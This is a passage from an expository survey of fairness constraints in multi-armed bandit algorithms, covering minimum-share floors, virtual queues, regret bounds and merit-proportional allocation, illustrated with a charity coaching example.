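Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 37 pairs of people, each with one person from the United States and one from India. A computer assigned quiz questions about the two countries and guaranteed each person about a third of them. The pairs answered 56.4% of questions correctly when the assignment took into account which country each question was about, and 48.8% when it did not. Each pair took a quiz under both conditions, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

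The same flexibility can make exclusion hard to see. In the charity example, the second group gets no interview practice, even though the charity meets its floor exactly. A crowd-work platform could likewise fill a worker's guaranteed share with tasks nobody else wants.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi et al., 2025) studies a related guarantee, a minimum revenue for each arm added up across contexts. Its example is a film platform that needs to keep its suppliers from leaving. The platform loses little revenue if it can meet a supplier's guarantee in categories where that supplier's films are nearly as popular as the best ones. A higher guarantee forces it to show the films in categories where they are much less popular, and beyond some point no policy can meet the guarantee. A separate minimum in every category would prevent suppliers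 from being excluded from any of them, but it would reduce revenue more and be harder to meet.

### Merit, need and the choice of number

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object that minimum-share rules take no account of merit. If the charity's third group had a success rate of 0.05, a 20% floor would still give it 2,000 places, and about 1,900 of the people who received them would not reach their goal. Defenders can reply that a floor is meant to be independent of results, as a minimum wage is, and that results still decide who gets the remaining places.

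This is a reasonable answer for very weak groups, but it doesn't help a group that is nearly the best. If the second group's success rate were 0.69 instead of 0.5, a system that maximised success above the floors would still give it 20% of places and the first group 60%, a threefold difference for a tiny difference in merit.

Equal floors also don't account for need. At ARMMAN, an equal guarantee would have used some of the scarce calls on women who were already listening to the messages. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) defends a minimum rate in medical settings because the usual methods never select many people. It reports that everyone can receive treatment without a significant loss in overall performance, but this can't hold where help is as scarce as it was at ARMMAN. Designers can set higher floors for people with greater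 needs, but they then have to measure need, and most of the fairness comes from that measurement rather than the floor.

Critics also object that the size of the floor is arbitrary. Nothing in the model favours 20% over 15% or 25%, yet each extra percentage point for the third group means 30 fewer successes for the charity in every 10,000 places. Defenders can reply that many useful rules, such as speed limits, contain somewhat arbitrary numbers, and that having no floor means choosing a floor of zero. How arbitrary the number is depends on the reason for it. An advertiser's contract specifies the number. If the aim is equal access, a natural choice is something close to a group's share of the applicants. If the aim is to preserve trust, experiments can show roughly where people start to lose it.

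### When the arm is not a person

In the housing example, the arms are men and women, but in many systems they are adverts, songs or articles, which have no interests of their own. Wang and colleagues argue that sellers, artists and writers depend on the exposure their items get. A website that promotes music albums may soon show only the one with the highest click rate, which could put artists who are almost as popular out of business. This justifies protecting the artists, but guaranteeing each item a minimum share is a crude way to do it, because a company with ten nearly identical adverts would get ten shares.

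Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, point out that minimum-share rules protect arms, not individuals with different characteristics. They discuss lending, where the system approves or rejects each applicant. If those two decisions are the arms, a floor on approvals doesn't stop a lender from accepting one person and refusing another with almost the same finances. They instead require that similar applicants have similar chances of approval. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy that obeys this rule also gives each decision some minimum share.

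## Algorithms that keep a minimum share

A system with a floor must use the same places to give every group its guaranteed share and to learn which group does best, so that it can allocate the remaining places well. The main designs all run an ordinary bandit algorithm and override it when a group is due a place. They differ in what triggers the override, which affects how long a group may wait, how much reward the system loses and which floors it can guarantee.

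Suppose the charity guarantees each of its three groups at least 10% of its 10,000 places. If it knew the success rates, it would give 8,000 places to the first group and 1,000 to each of the other two, and expect 6,500 successes.

### Debts in a virtual queue

Li and colleagues have the system keep an account of what it owes each arm, which they call a virtual queue. For the charity, the method works like this:

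1. Before each place, add 0.1 to every group's debt and subtract 1 from the debt of the group that got the last place. If a debt falls below zero, reset it to zero.
2. Estimate each group's success rate optimistically, with an uncertainty bonus like UCB1's.
3. Give the place to the group with the highest score, which is its debt plus η times its estimated success rate.

The designer chooses η, which sets how much debt it takes to outweigh a difference in success rates. Suppose η is 100 and the charity has already learned the rates, so the bonuses are negligible. The first group's score is 70, and the third group's is 40 plus its debt. The third group therefore gets nothing until its debt passes 30, which takes 300 places. The second group gets nothing for 200 places. Once its wait ends, each group gets about one place in ten, which stops its debt from growing but doesn't reduce it, so the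 third group stays about 30 places behind permanently.

This still satisfies a long-run guarantee, because 30 places are a negligible share of a million. Li and colleagues prove that the average debt stays below a fixed limit for any floors strictly inside the feasibility region, so every arm's share eventually reaches its floor. But the wait grows in proportion to η. If η is 1,000, the second group waits about 2,000 places and the third about 3,000.

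A very small η shortens the wait but wastes places. If η is 1, the third group can get a place once its debt passes 0.3. That place clears the debt, but the method doesn't carry the surplus forward, so the debt starts growing again from zero. When worked through by hand without the uncertainty bonuses, the rule gives each of the weaker groups one place in five, twice its floor.

Li and colleagues prove a regret bound that includes this waste. They measure regret against the best policy that obeys the floors, and one part of the bound is N / (2η) per round, where N is the number of arms. With three groups and η at 100, this part comes to 150 successes over 10,000 places. The rest of the bound covers successes lost while learning and adds about 2,590, far more than the charity is likely to lose. The bound is loose partly because it must hold for any success rates.

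Li and colleagues tried η at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in a three-arm simulation. All four versions met the floors by round 20,000, and regret was close to zero when η was 100 or more. The largest value took the longest to reach the floors, so they judged 100 a good compromise. A comparison algorithm without debts collected more reward than the best fair policy could, but it gave one arm 40% of rounds instead of the required 50%.

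Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Sleeping Arms and Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, made two changes to this method. They replaced the optimistic estimates with Thompson sampling, which cuts the learning part of the bound in the coaching example to about 2,110 and did better in their experiments. They also redefined an arm's debt as the total number of rounds it has been due since the start, minus the total it has received. They did this to avoid accumulating rounding errors, but the new definition also records any surplus, so it should prevent the waste at small values of η.

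Wu and Li remove the lasting debt by making their queue, which counts rewards instead of rounds, grow slightly faster than the floor requires. For the charity, this would mean adding 0.11 to each debt instead of 0.1. With η at 100, the third group would then make up one place of its shortfall in every 100 and catch up after about 3,000 places. Each weaker group would get 11% of places in the long run, and the charity would lose about 50 more successes in every 10,000 places. Wu and Li prove that the accumulated shortfall under their algorithm is zero after a certain number of rounds.

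### Serving the group that is furthest behind

Patil and colleagues use a simpler override. Before each place, their algorithm, FAIR-LEARN, works out every group's exact shortfall:

exact shortfall = floor × (places given out so far) − (places the group has had)

If any group's exact shortfall is greater than the tolerance α, the place goes to the group that is furthest behind. Otherwise, any ordinary bandit algorithm can choose. Patil and colleagues use the name FAIR-UCB for the version with UCB1.

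One of their test cases has the same success rates as the coaching example, with floors of 20%, 30% and 25% and a tolerance of zero. The table shows how the first ten places are assigned. It assumes a learner that would always pick the first group, so places go to the other groups only because of the floors.

| Place | Exact shortfall: first group | Second group | Third group | What decides | Group served |
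|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Learner | 1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Floor | 2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | Floor | 3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.25 | Learner | 1 |
| 5 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Floor | 2 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Floor | 3 |
| 7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 | Learner | 1 |
| 8 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −0.25 | Floor | 2 |
| 9 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0 | Learner | 1 |
| 10 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 0.25 | Floor | 3 |

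At the end, the groups have 4, 3 and 3 places, and their floors are 2, 3 and 2.5. A learner that explored more would have triggered the floor less often, because the places it gives a group also count towards that group's floor.

The guarantee holds after every place, whatever the learner does. Several groups could fall behind together, since the system can serve only one at a time, but Patil and colleagues show that no group's exact shortfall ever reaches α + 1. If α is a whole number, the shortfall after rounding down is therefore never more than α, as the guarantee requires.

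For three groups with floors below 50%, the proof goes roughly as follows. It divides the range from α to α + 1 into a lower half and an upper half. When a group misses a place, its shortfall rises by its floor, which is less than half a place, so it can't jump from below α into the upper half in one step. When a group gets a place, its shortfall falls by more than half a place, so it can't be in the upper half afterwards. Because the floors add up to less than 100%, the three shortfalls add up to less than zero, so at least one group's shortfall is below α.

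Suppose that at most one group is in the upper half, as is true at the start. If there is one, it is the furthest behind, so it gets the next place and leaves the upper half. At most one other group can be in the lower half, and only that group could then move up. If the upper half is empty, the lower half may contain two groups, but the system serves the one further behind, so only the other can move up. So there is never more than one group in the upper half, and that group always gets a place before its shortfall reaches α + 1.

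With k arms, the same argument uses k − 1 bands and needs every floor to be below 1/(k − 1). This limit is looser than the 1/k cap that Patil and colleagues favour for fairness, but it still matters when there are many arms. In one of their simulations, with twelve arms, the limit was about 9% but three arms had floors of 30%. FAIR-LEARN's guarantee failed, although the exact shortfalls stayed below two. They conjecture that the error never exceeds one extra place when the floors add up to less than 100%. The virtual queue has no such limit on individual floors, but its guarantee for any particular moment is much weaker.

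### Reserved places and random draws

Claure and colleagues schedule the override in advance. In the strict version of their algorithm, the designer divides the rounds into blocks of length 1/floor and reserves one round per block for each arm. With floors of 10%, the charity would use blocks of ten places. It might reserve places 1, 4 and 7 for the first, second and third groups and let a UCB algorithm decide the other seven. After t places, a group's share is at least its floor minus 1/t.

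The reserved places also give the algorithm information about each group, so it needs to explore less in the remaining places. The main term of the regret bound is an eighth lower than it would be without floors. But places that a group gets through exploration are added to its reserved ones, so a weaker group tends to get slightly more than its floor, which reduces the reward somewhat.

In return, the strict version serves arms more regularly than FAIR-LEARN. Patil and colleagues report a simulation with five arms and floors of 1%, in which FAIR-LEARN served the second-best arm only nine times between rounds 5,000 and 15,000. If the tolerance was zero, the arm must have had at least 141 turns by round 5,000, when its floor required only 50, and the surplus counted toward its floor in later rounds. With reserved places, it would have had about 100 turns over the same 10,000 rounds, because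 a surplus doesn't cancel later reservations.

The other version by Claure and colleagues uses a random draw and gives only an *ex ante* guarantee. For each place, the charity follows the UCB algorithm with probability 70% and otherwise picks one of the three groups at random, so every group has at least a 10% chance. This version is easy to add to an existing system because the charity doesn't have to track whether each group has received its minimum share. It also prevents anyone from predicting which group will get which place, whereas applicants who knew a fixed schedule could try to time their arrival.

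### Regret against a fair benchmark

Ordinary regret makes even a perfect policy that keeps floors look bad. Patil and colleagues therefore define r-regret, which compares a system with the best policy that obeys the floors:

r-regret = sum over all arms of gap × (expected rounds − rounds the floor requires)

The floor guarantees a group a number of rounds equal to the floor times the horizon T, rounded down, minus the tolerance α, or zero if that is negative. Only the places a weaker group gets beyond this guaranteed number add to r-regret. A system that breaks the floors can have negative r-regret, so the measure makes sense only for systems that keep them.

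For FAIR-UCB, they prove that r-regret is at most

(1 + π²/3) × (sum of all gaps) + sum over the arms that are short of evidence of gap × (8 ln T / gap² − (floor × T − α))

An arm is short of evidence if the floor guarantees it fewer rounds (floor × T − α) than are needed for UCB1 to reliably identify it as weaker (8 ln T / gap²). Rounds required by the floor and rounds chosen by the learner count equally as exploration, so the learner has to add only the missing rounds.

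In the coaching example with 10% floors and zero tolerance, the third group's floor gives it 1,000 places. UCB1 needs at most 819 to determine the group's rank, so the floor provides all the exploration required. The second group's floor also gives it 1,000 places, but UCB1 might need 1,842. Each of the additional 842 places would lose 0.2 successes, or about 168 in total. Adding the small constant term gives an r-regret bound of about 171.

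This is much less than the bound of about 616 on ordinary regret under plain UCB1, but it doesn't mean that the charity helps more people. The 171 is a loss from 6,500 successes and the 616 is a loss from 7,000, so the bounds guarantee at least 6,329 successes with the floors and 6,384 without them. The true losses are probably smaller in both cases. Khamaru and Zhang's formula gives a loss of only about 109 successes for plain UCB1. A system with the floors would lose at least 500 of the 7,000, so the floors would reduce the number of successes by about 390.

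The second group's floor alone gives UCB1 enough evidence once the horizon passes roughly 19,800 places. After that, the bound on r-regret stays at about two successes however long the programme runs. The cost of the floors themselves keeps growing:

| Places in total | Bound on FAIR-UCB's r-regret | Successes lost to the floors | Bound on FAIR-UCB's ordinary regret | Bound on UCB1's ordinary regret |
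|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 171 | 500 | 671 | 616 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 662 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,002 | 770 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 50,000 | 50,002 | 923 |

The third column grows because of the floors. Each weaker group must get at least floor × T − α places, and each of those places lowers expected successes by the group's gap. For the charity this is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05 successes per place, whichever algorithm it uses. Patil and colleagues state a bound on FAIR-UCB's ordinary regret in both the preprint and the journal version of their paper, but the printed formula counts both the floor and the exploration for the same set of arms. The two cases in their proof give the correct version, in which each weaker arm adds to the regret its gap times the larger of floor × T − α and 8 ln T / gap², plus the small constant term.

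A positive floor for every group also protects against the greedy rule's worst mistake. Patil and colleagues observe that, with such floors, even a simple learner that goes by average results has constant r-regret in the long run. If early bad luck made the charity's first group look worst, the group would still get a tenth of the places, and the charity would eventually collect enough results to correct the mistake. But if only some groups had a floor, the charity would still need to explore the others, and r-regret could keep growing with the logarithm of the horizon.

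Because r-regret ignores the timing of places, a charity that knows its horizon can do just as well by meeting the floors first. A variant by Patil and colleagues would give each group 1,000 places at the start and let UCB1 allocate the remaining 7,000, with the same bound of 171. But if the charity served the groups one after another, the third group would get none of the first 2,000 places, which would take 40 weeks to fill at 50 a week. After the 3,000 guaranteed places, the weaker groups might get very few more for nearly three years.

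### What the simulations found

Patil and colleagues tested the effect of the tolerance with ten arms over a million rounds. The best arm's mean reward was 0.8, the others' were 0.02 to 0.10 lower, and every arm was guaranteed at least 5% of the rounds. With no tolerance, each of the nine weaker arms gets at least 50,000 rounds, which reduces the total reward by at least 27,000 from a possible 800,000.

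Ordinary regret fell as the tolerance rose, then dropped sharply beyond a threshold to the low level of plain UCB1. In theory, UCB1 needs at most about 11,000 rounds to rule out the weakest arm, which is guaranteed 50,000, so the arm's floor stops affecting the result only if the tolerance is above roughly 39,000. At that tolerance, the arm could fall 39,000 rounds short of its guarantee. Small tolerances reduce regret very little by comparison. For the charity, a tolerance of 100 places adds at most 50 successes in total, however long the programme lasts.

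On the same ten arms, FAIR-UCB and the virtual-queue method had similar r-regret but differed in how well they kept the floors. In the three-arm case from the table above, the largest shortfall under the virtual queue rose throughout the first 200 rounds and levelled off only after more than 20,000, as one would expect from a debt that stops growing but never goes away. FAIR-UCB stayed within its guarantee the whole time.

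Patil and colleagues also ran FAIR-LEARN with Thompson sampling as the learner. Over 80,000 rounds, this version settled on the best arm faster than FAIR-UCB did. All of these tests used artificial data with fixed success rates, so they check the theory but don't show how well the methods would work for real applicants whose chances of success change.

### Absent arms, contexts and promised rewards

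Li and colleagues designed the virtual queue for arms that are sometimes unavailable, such as a worker who is off shift. Only the available arms compete for a round, but the debts of absent arms keep growing, so an arm that returns after a long absence has high priority. The guarantee of Patil and colleagues can't fully carry over to this setting, although they write that it does, because no algorithm can choose an unavailable arm. If a group with a 30% floor is absent for the first ten places, it will be three places behind, and a long enough absence will put it behind by more than any fixed tolerance.

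When the system sees a context before it chooses, a floor that applies across all contexts prevents it from running a separate bandit for each one. In the charity's case, if the second group misses a place in interview practice, that affects how many places it needs in computer training. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the probabilities for all contexts together. Before each round, their algorithm looks among the sets of probabilities that meet the floor for the one that does best on estimated past results, with a penalty for putting nearly all the weight on one arm.

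Chen and colleagues do not assume that success rates stay the same over time, and their regret bound is essentially the one for the same problem without floors. For two groups and two kinds of coaching, the bound is about 250 fewer successes in 10,000 places than the best fixed policy that meets the floor. Their basic algorithm needs to know how often each context occurs. In simulations where one context occurred in 90% of rounds and another in 10%, floors began to reduce performance above 10%, because an arm that was better only in the rarer context then had to take some rounds in the common one.

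Floors on rewards are harder to keep than floors on rounds, because the system doesn't know how many rounds an arm will need. Suppose the charity promises the third group one success for every ten places it hands out overall, and the group's true success rate could be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45. An optimistic algorithm would assume a rate of 0.45 and reserve 22% of places for the group, while a pessimistic one would assume 0.35 and reserve 29%. The optimistic approach prioritises total revenue, and the pessimistic one prioritises the guarantee. Ben Yahmed and colleagues analyse algorithms of both kinds and prove limits on each one's regret and on the amount by which it breaks the guarantee.

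Computation can also be a problem when the system serves several arms at once. If any combination is possible, the virtual-queue method can simply take the arms with the highest scores. But if only some combinations work, for instance because neighbouring wireless devices would interfere with each other, the system may have to compare a huge number of sets. *On the Low-Complexity of Fair Learning for Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025) explicitly aims for less computation, as well as high reward and a minimum average reward for each arm.

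### Floors for restless bandits

In a restless bandit, such as ARMMAN's system for choosing which mothers to call, neglect can become permanent. Arms that get no help may slip into a bad state in which help does little good, which makes the system even less likely to choose them. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a case in which the usual method served 30% of the arms more than 50 times each and half of the arms not at all.

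*Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) identifies two common kinds of floor for this setting, one guaranteeing service at least once in every fixed period and the other a minimum chance of service at each step. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* develops ProbFair, an algorithm that uses the second kind, and applies it to support for people who often find it hard to keep using CPAP, a breathing device for sleep. It reports that ProbFair preserves the benefits of the support while keeping the floors. Because ProbFair is a planning method, it leaves open how a system should keep floors while it is still learning how people respond.

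Wang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, address this with an algorithm called Fair-UCRL, which works in episodes:

1. At the start of each episode, it uses the data so far to work out a range of plausible chances that each arm will move from one state to another, with or without help.
2. Within those ranges, it looks for the most favourable plan that meets every arm's floor and keeps to the budget on average.
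3. It gives each arm an index, which is the fraction of the time that the plan would serve an arm in its current state.
4. In every round, it serves the arms with the highest indices, up to the exact budget.

The algorithm always keeps to the budget, but it may fall below the floors while it learns. Wang, Xiong and Li prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total shortfall from each floor grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

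This bound is of little use to a short programme. In the first ARMMAN trial, an equal minimum share would have been at most about a fifth of a call per woman in total. The bound on the shortfall would be more than 460 calls per woman, so it would hold even if a woman were never called. Performance in practice may be much better than the bound.

*Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (2026) treats minimum shares as one case of a more general rule, in which each arm has its own penalty and its own limit on that penalty. If an arm incurs a penalty in every round the system doesn't serve it, the limit acts as a minimum share. Other penalties can represent a device's energy use or an advertiser's budget.

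The general model discounts later rounds, which weakens the protection a floor offers over time. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, the first eleven rounds carry more than 10% of the total weight, so a system could meet a 10% floor by serving an arm in those rounds and never again.

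## The case for shares that follow merit

A floor guarantees a group a minimum share whatever its results. Other rules let shares depend on results but limit how a system may act on them. Supporters of these rules object that ordinary bandit algorithms favour one group over another before there is good evidence that it does better, and that they turn a tiny difference in success into a huge difference in treatment.

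### Never favouring a worse arm

Research on fairness in bandits began with the complaint about evidence. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, call an algorithm δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies this condition in every round and for every pair of arms i and j:

chance of choosing i > chance of choosing j only if mean reward of i > mean reward of j

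A charity that knew the success rates could give every place to the first group and still obey this rule. A charity that drew a group at random for every place would also obey it, because each group would have the same chance. UCB1 breaks the rule almost at once because it starts by giving each group one place in turn. When the third group's turn comes, that group is certain to get the place and the first group has no chance, despite its higher success rate. Reserving a place for a weaker group under a floor breaks the rule in the same way.

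Joseph and colleagues propose an algorithm called FairBandits that favours a group only when the data justify it. For the charity, it works like this:

1. For each group, compute a confidence interval, which is the success rate so far plus or minus √(ln(π²(t + 1)² / 3δ) / 2n). Here t is the number of places given out so far and n is the number that went to the group.
2. Find the group whose interval reaches highest.
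3. Keep every group that is chained to it. Two groups are linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them.
4. Drop the other groups permanently, and draw one of the remaining groups at random with equal chances.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and the records match the true rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. After about 450 places each, the third group's interval no longer overlaps the first's, so the charity can be confident that the third group is worse than the first. But it still can't tell the third from the second, or the second from the first, so it must treat the third as well as the second and the second as well as the first, which means treating all three alike. The second group's interval separates from the first's only after about 1,100 places each, or 3,300 in total, and the charity then drops both weaker groups.

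Chains become a serious problem when there are many arms. If k arms share t rounds equally, each interval is roughly √(k/t) wide. The worst arm in a chain of k intervals can be k such widths below the best, so the expected loss per round can be as large as √(k³/t). This becomes small only when t is well above k³, which is 125,000 for 50 arms. Without the fairness rule, an algorithm can guarantee a small loss per round after a number of rounds proportional to k.

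Joseph and colleagues prove that no δ-fair algorithm can avoid the k³ dependence. In their hard case, the possible success rates run from about one third to two thirds in steps of 1/(3k). Each arm has one of two adjacent rates, with equal probability. Neighbouring arms have one possible rate in common, so they have a one-in-four chance of being equal. Finding out which rate an arm has takes a number of results proportional to k². Until the algorithm has them, it can't rule out that neighbours are equal, so it has to give each arm the same chance as the next one up, and therefore all arms the same chance. Collecting that many results from each of k arms takes a number of rounds proportional to k³. If k is large, random choice during that time falls short of the best arm by about 1/6 of a success per round.

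This loss is surprising because the best policy satisfies the rule, so a charity that knows the success rates loses nothing by following it. A charity that is still learning the rates would normally act on early signs, shifting places towards the group that looks best and occasionally returning to the others to check. The rule forbids this because an early sign may be wrong, and the charity would then be favouring a worse group. The charity has to gather its evidence by serving all groups equally, which means giving many more places to the weaker ones.

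### Learners that must admit ignorance

Joseph and colleagues also study the contextual case, in which each arm is a population and one applicant with known features arrives from each population in every round. The rule now compares individuals. A lender may give fewer loans to a population that repays less often, but when that population's applicant is at least as good as the others, the lender must not favour the others.

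They show that this problem is closely tied to an older one called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner sees one case at a time and must either predict its value accurately or output "I don't know". The key measure is how often it may have to output "I don't know".

Any KWIK learner can be turned into a fair bandit algorithm. The system runs one learner for each population. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the system picks an applicant at random with equal chances. Otherwise, it puts a small interval around each prediction and draws at random among the applicants whose intervals are linked to the highest one by a chain of overlaps.

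The conversion also works in reverse. A fair algorithm can predict an applicant's value by comparing the applicant with imaginary rivals worth 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, one at a time. The algorithm can favour only the better of the two, so the point where its preference switches reveals the applicant's value. If it has no preference in two or more comparisons, the prediction is "I don't know". This can't happen often if the algorithm has low regret, because having no preference between the applicant and a rival of clearly different value loses reward.

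Because of this link, fairness slows learning more when it is harder for the learner to become certain. If value is a weighted sum of d features, a fair algorithm can still learn, with regret that grows roughly as T^(4/5) over a horizon of T rounds, compared with the usual √T. Other problems become much harder. Suppose an applicant repays only if several yes-or-no conditions all hold, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default, and the lender doesn't know which of the d recorded features matter. An ordinary algorithm can start by assuming that all of them do and drop a feature whenever somebody without it repays. Its total regret stays below a fixed multiple of k²d, but it sometimes turns away a qualified applicant while accepting another, which the rule forbids. Any fair algorithm must lose a constant amount per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially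 with d.

### From log T to log squared T

The outlook is better when the arms stay the same and the contexts arrive at random. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a video platform that picks one creator's work for each viewer. They apply a strict form of Joseph and colleagues' rule, called uniform fairness. With high probability, the condition must hold in every round for every possible viewer, including types the platform has rarely seen.

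If rewards are a weighted sum of the viewer's features, uniform fairness raises the lowest achievable regret from order log T to order log² T. Zhang and Wang prove this by giving an algorithm that achieves the higher rate and showing that no uniformly fair algorithm can achieve a lower one. The extra factor, ln T, is about 9 for 10,000 rounds and 14 for a million, though constants also matter in practice.

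The extra factor comes from the "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone", the set of viewers for whom two creators are too close to rank. After t rounds, these are the viewers for whom the difference between the creators is below roughly √(log T / t), and the platform must choose equally between the two creators for all of them. The chance that the next viewer is in the zone is proportional to this threshold, and the loss for such a viewer is at most about the same size. The expected loss in round t is therefore about (log T)/t, which adds up to about log² T over all T rounds. An ordinary learner can follow its best guess, which is typically wrong only when the difference is below about 1/√t, so it loses about 1/t per round and log T in total.

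These rates depend on the assumption that each arm is clearly the best for some fraction of contexts. Every creator then keeps getting viewers, and the platform keeps getting data. The coaching example has no contexts, and one group is always best, so the result doesn't apply.

### Shares in proportion to merit

The rule against favouring a worse arm gives little help to a group that is nearly the best. If two groups have success rates of 0.70 and 0.69, FairBandits treats them alike for about 1.4 million places and then gives every later place to the first. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that a slightly better group can win every time, although many individuals in the other group would have done better than the person chosen. They also object that the rule permits a random choice between two groups even when one is much better.

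Their alternative, calibrated fairness, chooses each arm with the probability that it would give the best result in a single trial. Suppose one arm always pays 1, while another pays 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher mean, 1 against 0.8, so an ordinary bandit would settle on it. Calibrated fairness gives the second arm 40% of rounds, because it pays more 40% of the time, and gives the first arm the other 60%.

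Suppose the charity coached one person from each group and drew lots among those who succeeded, or among all three if nobody did. Each group's calibrated share is its chance of winning, which is about 46% for the first group, 30% for the second and 24% for the third.

Liu and colleagues add a condition called smooth fairness, under which arms with similar distributions of results must have similar chances of being chosen. For success-or-failure results, their algorithm keeps the difference between two groups' chances below twice the difference between their success rates, plus a small tolerance. Groups with success rates of 0.70 and 0.69 would have chances at most about two percentage points apart. Smooth fairness isn't enough by itself, because it would let the charity favour the weaker of two groups.

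The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling. It first picks groups at random until each has a minimum number of results. Then it draws a plausible success rate for each group, as Thompson sampling does, and uses each rate to simulate one person's success or failure. It gives the place to a group with a simulated success and settles ties at random. This simulation keeps the weaker groups' chances from shrinking towards zero, as they would in ordinary Thompson sampling.

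Wang and colleagues replace the comparison of single trials with a merit function f, which turns an arm's mean reward into the size of its claim. Under their rule, fairness of exposure, each arm's share is

f(its mean reward) / (sum of f over all arms' mean rewards)

If merit equals the success rate, the charity's three groups have merits of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 1.6. The first group gets 0.7/1.6, or 43.75% of places, the second 31.25% and the third 25%. If the second group's rate were 0.69, it would get 38.5%, almost the same as the first group's 39.1%, whereas the 20% floor gave it only a third as many places as the first group.

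The merit function determines most of the outcome:

| Merit function | First group (0.7) | Second group (0.5) | Third group (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Success rate | 43.75% | 31.25% | 25% |
| Success rate squared | 54.4% | 27.8% | 17.8% |
| Fifth power of success rate | 80.2% | 14.9% | 4.9% |

An infinitely steep merit function gives everything to the best group, as in the ordinary bandit problem. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of function to the designer because it depends on the application. This makes the rule flexible, but "in proportion to merit" determines little about the shares until someone justifies a particular function. Critics called the size of a floor arbitrary, and the steepness of a merit function is open to the same criticism.

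Shares also depend on how the designer divides people into arms. If the charity split its first group into two halves with the same success rate, the merits would be 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The two halves would together get 61% of places instead of 43.75%, though nobody's merit had changed.

### Learning the fair shares

A system that is still learning can't give exactly the right shares, so both papers measure how far it falls short. Liu and colleagues define fairness regret as the amount by which arms' chances fall below their calibrated shares, added up over all arms and rounds. Wang and colleagues count deviations in both directions:

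fairness regret = sum over rounds and arms of |fair share − actual chance|

Reward regret is the reward lost compared with the policy that gives every arm its fair share. A good algorithm has to keep both reward regret and fairness regret low. A charity that gave all 10,000 places to the first group would have a reward regret of −1,375, because it would get more successes than the fair policy, but its fairness regret would be 11,250, or 1.125 per place.

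FairX-UCB, an algorithm from Wang and colleagues, puts a confidence interval around each group's success rate. It then searches for the rates within those intervals that would produce the most successes if the charity divided places in proportion to merit. It sets the shares from those rates and draws a group accordingly. The search can be hard to compute, and FairX-TS avoids it by drawing one plausible rate per group, as in Thompson sampling. If the draws were 0.68, 0.53 and 0.41, the next place would go to the first group with probability 42%, the second with 33% and the third with 25%.

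Apart from logarithmic factors, both algorithms have reward regret of order √(KT) for K arms, the same as in the ordinary problem, and fairness regret of order (L/γ)√(KT), where L is the steepest slope of the merit function and γ is the smallest merit any arm can have. Liu and colleagues had proved a weaker bound of order (KT)^(2/3) for their algorithm. With three groups and 10,000 places, √(KT) is about 173 and (KT)^(2/3) is about 965, before constants.

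Wang and colleagues prove that the conditions on the merit function are necessary. If merits can be close to zero, or the function can be extremely steep, then in some cases any algorithm's fairness regret grows in proportion to T. Suppose merit equals the success rate and two groups succeed 1% and 2% of the time. Their fair shares are one third and two thirds, but if both rates were 1%, the shares would be equal. The system needs a very large number of results to tell these cases apart, and it gets the shares wrong in the meantime. Adding a small constant to every group's merit solves this problem, but it also gives some places to groups that almost never succeed.

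*Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to teams, where a system selects several arms at once and receives only their joint result as feedback. It measures an arm's merit by a version of the Shapley value, which is a member's average contribution to the teams it could join, and sets the arm's chance of selection in proportion to its merit.

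### Similar people, similar chances

All the rules so far protect arms, which is of little use to people when the arms are treatments. The rule of Xue and colleagues, that similar applicants should have similar chances, protects the people instead. It follows an idea that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, and it limits how quickly a person's chance of getting a treatment may change with that person's features:

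|chance for person x − chance for person y| ≤ L × (distance between their features)

A smaller L makes the rule stricter. Suppose the charity offers each applicant either personal coaching or a class, and describes each applicant by a score between 0 and 1. Compared with the class, coaching changes the chance of success by the score minus 0.5, so it is better for applicants above 0.5 and worse for those below. The policy with the most successes coaches everyone above 0.5 and nobody below. An applicant who scores 0.51 gets coaching and one who scores 0.49 doesn't, though the choice changes each one's chance of success by only one percentage point.

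If L is 4, a difference of 0.01 in the score can change the chance of coaching by at most four percentage points. With scores spread evenly, the best policy that obeys the rule never gives coaching below 0.375 and always gives it above 0.625. Between those scores, the chance rises steadily from 0 to 1, reaching one half at the cut-off. The protection is *ex ante*, because two applicants with the same score have the same chance of coaching but can still end up in different programmes.

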